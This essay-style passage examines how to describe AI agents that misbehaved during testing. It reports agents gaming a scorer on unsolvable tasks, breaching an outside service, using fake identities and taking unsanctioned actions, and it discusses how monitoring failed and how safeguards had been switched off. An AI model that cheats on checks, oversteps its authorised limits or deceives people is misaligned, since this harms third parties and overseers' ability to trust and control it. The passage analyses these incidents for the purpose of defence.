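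Goedecke lists behaviours that someone who thought of the agents in human terms would expect: they worked together on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to help. Goedecke compares describing agents this way to how people talk about chess programs. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than saying that the program multiplied some numbers, and nobody has to believe that the program has feelings. The same is true of "the agents were trying to get a passing score." That explanation is short, fits the notes the investigators read, and would have led a defender to protect the scorer.

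However, Goedecke chose these behaviours after they were already known, and people vary too much for "human-like" to predict much on its own. Given an impossible task, an honest employee would report that it was impossible, while a dishonest one might cheat, and both would be acting like humans. Goedecke also counts it as agreement with the human-like view to say that a text-predicting program trained on human writing would act like humans. That may be fair, but it means few results could count against the human-like view. The persona selection model has a similar problem.

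The Cybernetic Forests essay instead looks for causes in the test. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, left a route to the internet through the package store, and included tasks that no model had ever solved. The essay's best evidence is that these unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed. This suggests that the cheating had much to do with the situation, and it gives OpenAI something specific to change. The pattern also resembles the "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles from research on people, since the same agents might have behaved unremarkably on tasks they could solve.

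The essay also argues that 1,200 agents are one model run 1,200 times, so if one makes a mistake, all of them may make it. This is a useful correction to Patel's word "civilization", which suggests a varied population. But it goes a little too far, because runs of the same model took different roles and some refused to take part. "Civilization" does fit in one respect, because a practice may have outlasted the agents who began it. OpenAI reports that the agents who rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had been in training while an earlier board existed.

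Human terms do better or worse depending on the term. The table sets four of them against the investigators' findings.

| Term | What fits | What the term gets wrong or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborated | Agents shared tools and results on a message board | About 95 per cent of the activity came from one model, so their agreement was not independent |
| Sacrificed themselves | Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for others | The model can run again, so this costs it far less than the word suggests |
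| Deceived people | An agent in AISI's test used fake identities | AISI is not certain that the agent took the people it contacted to be real |
| Went rogue | Agents in both incidents did things that nobody had authorised | They were still pursuing the tasks that their testers had set |

"Rogue" is the least useful of the four for a defender because it directs attention to the agent's character rather than the staff's actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity. They traced it to a test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from it until 19 July. The Cybernetic Forests essay is therefore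 wrong that OpenAI did not monitor the test, but people's decisions are, as it argues, a large part of the explanation.

Goedecke replies that describing AI systems in human terms does not excuse anyone, because if a group of overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face, everyone would still blame the company that employed them. This is a good answer to the charge that human terms must shift the blame, but a headline can still leave out the organization responsible. *Scientific American* covered the AISI incident under the title *AI agents went rogue again*. In its report, AISI calls the actions "unsanctioned" and lists its own contributions to them. It had allowed internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster,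 2026) quotes the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who concluded from the incident that detection after the fact will not be enough.

Readers could also mistake AISI's counts for evidence that one model is deceptive and the other nearly honest. The two models may well differ, but the test was not designed to measure the difference. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but most of the 19 belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. The contrast is smaller when counted by run, with unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Even those runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

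An explanation is more convincing if changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour. AISI found that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which probably pushed them towards forbidden ones. Yet in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions cannot be the whole cause. The alert team can run a similar check on its missed attack by giving the agent the same alert 20 times with the manager's note asking for a quick answer and 20 times without it. If the agent closes the alert 15 times with the note and twice without it, the team has found something it can fix, which it would have missed by simply judging the agent careless.
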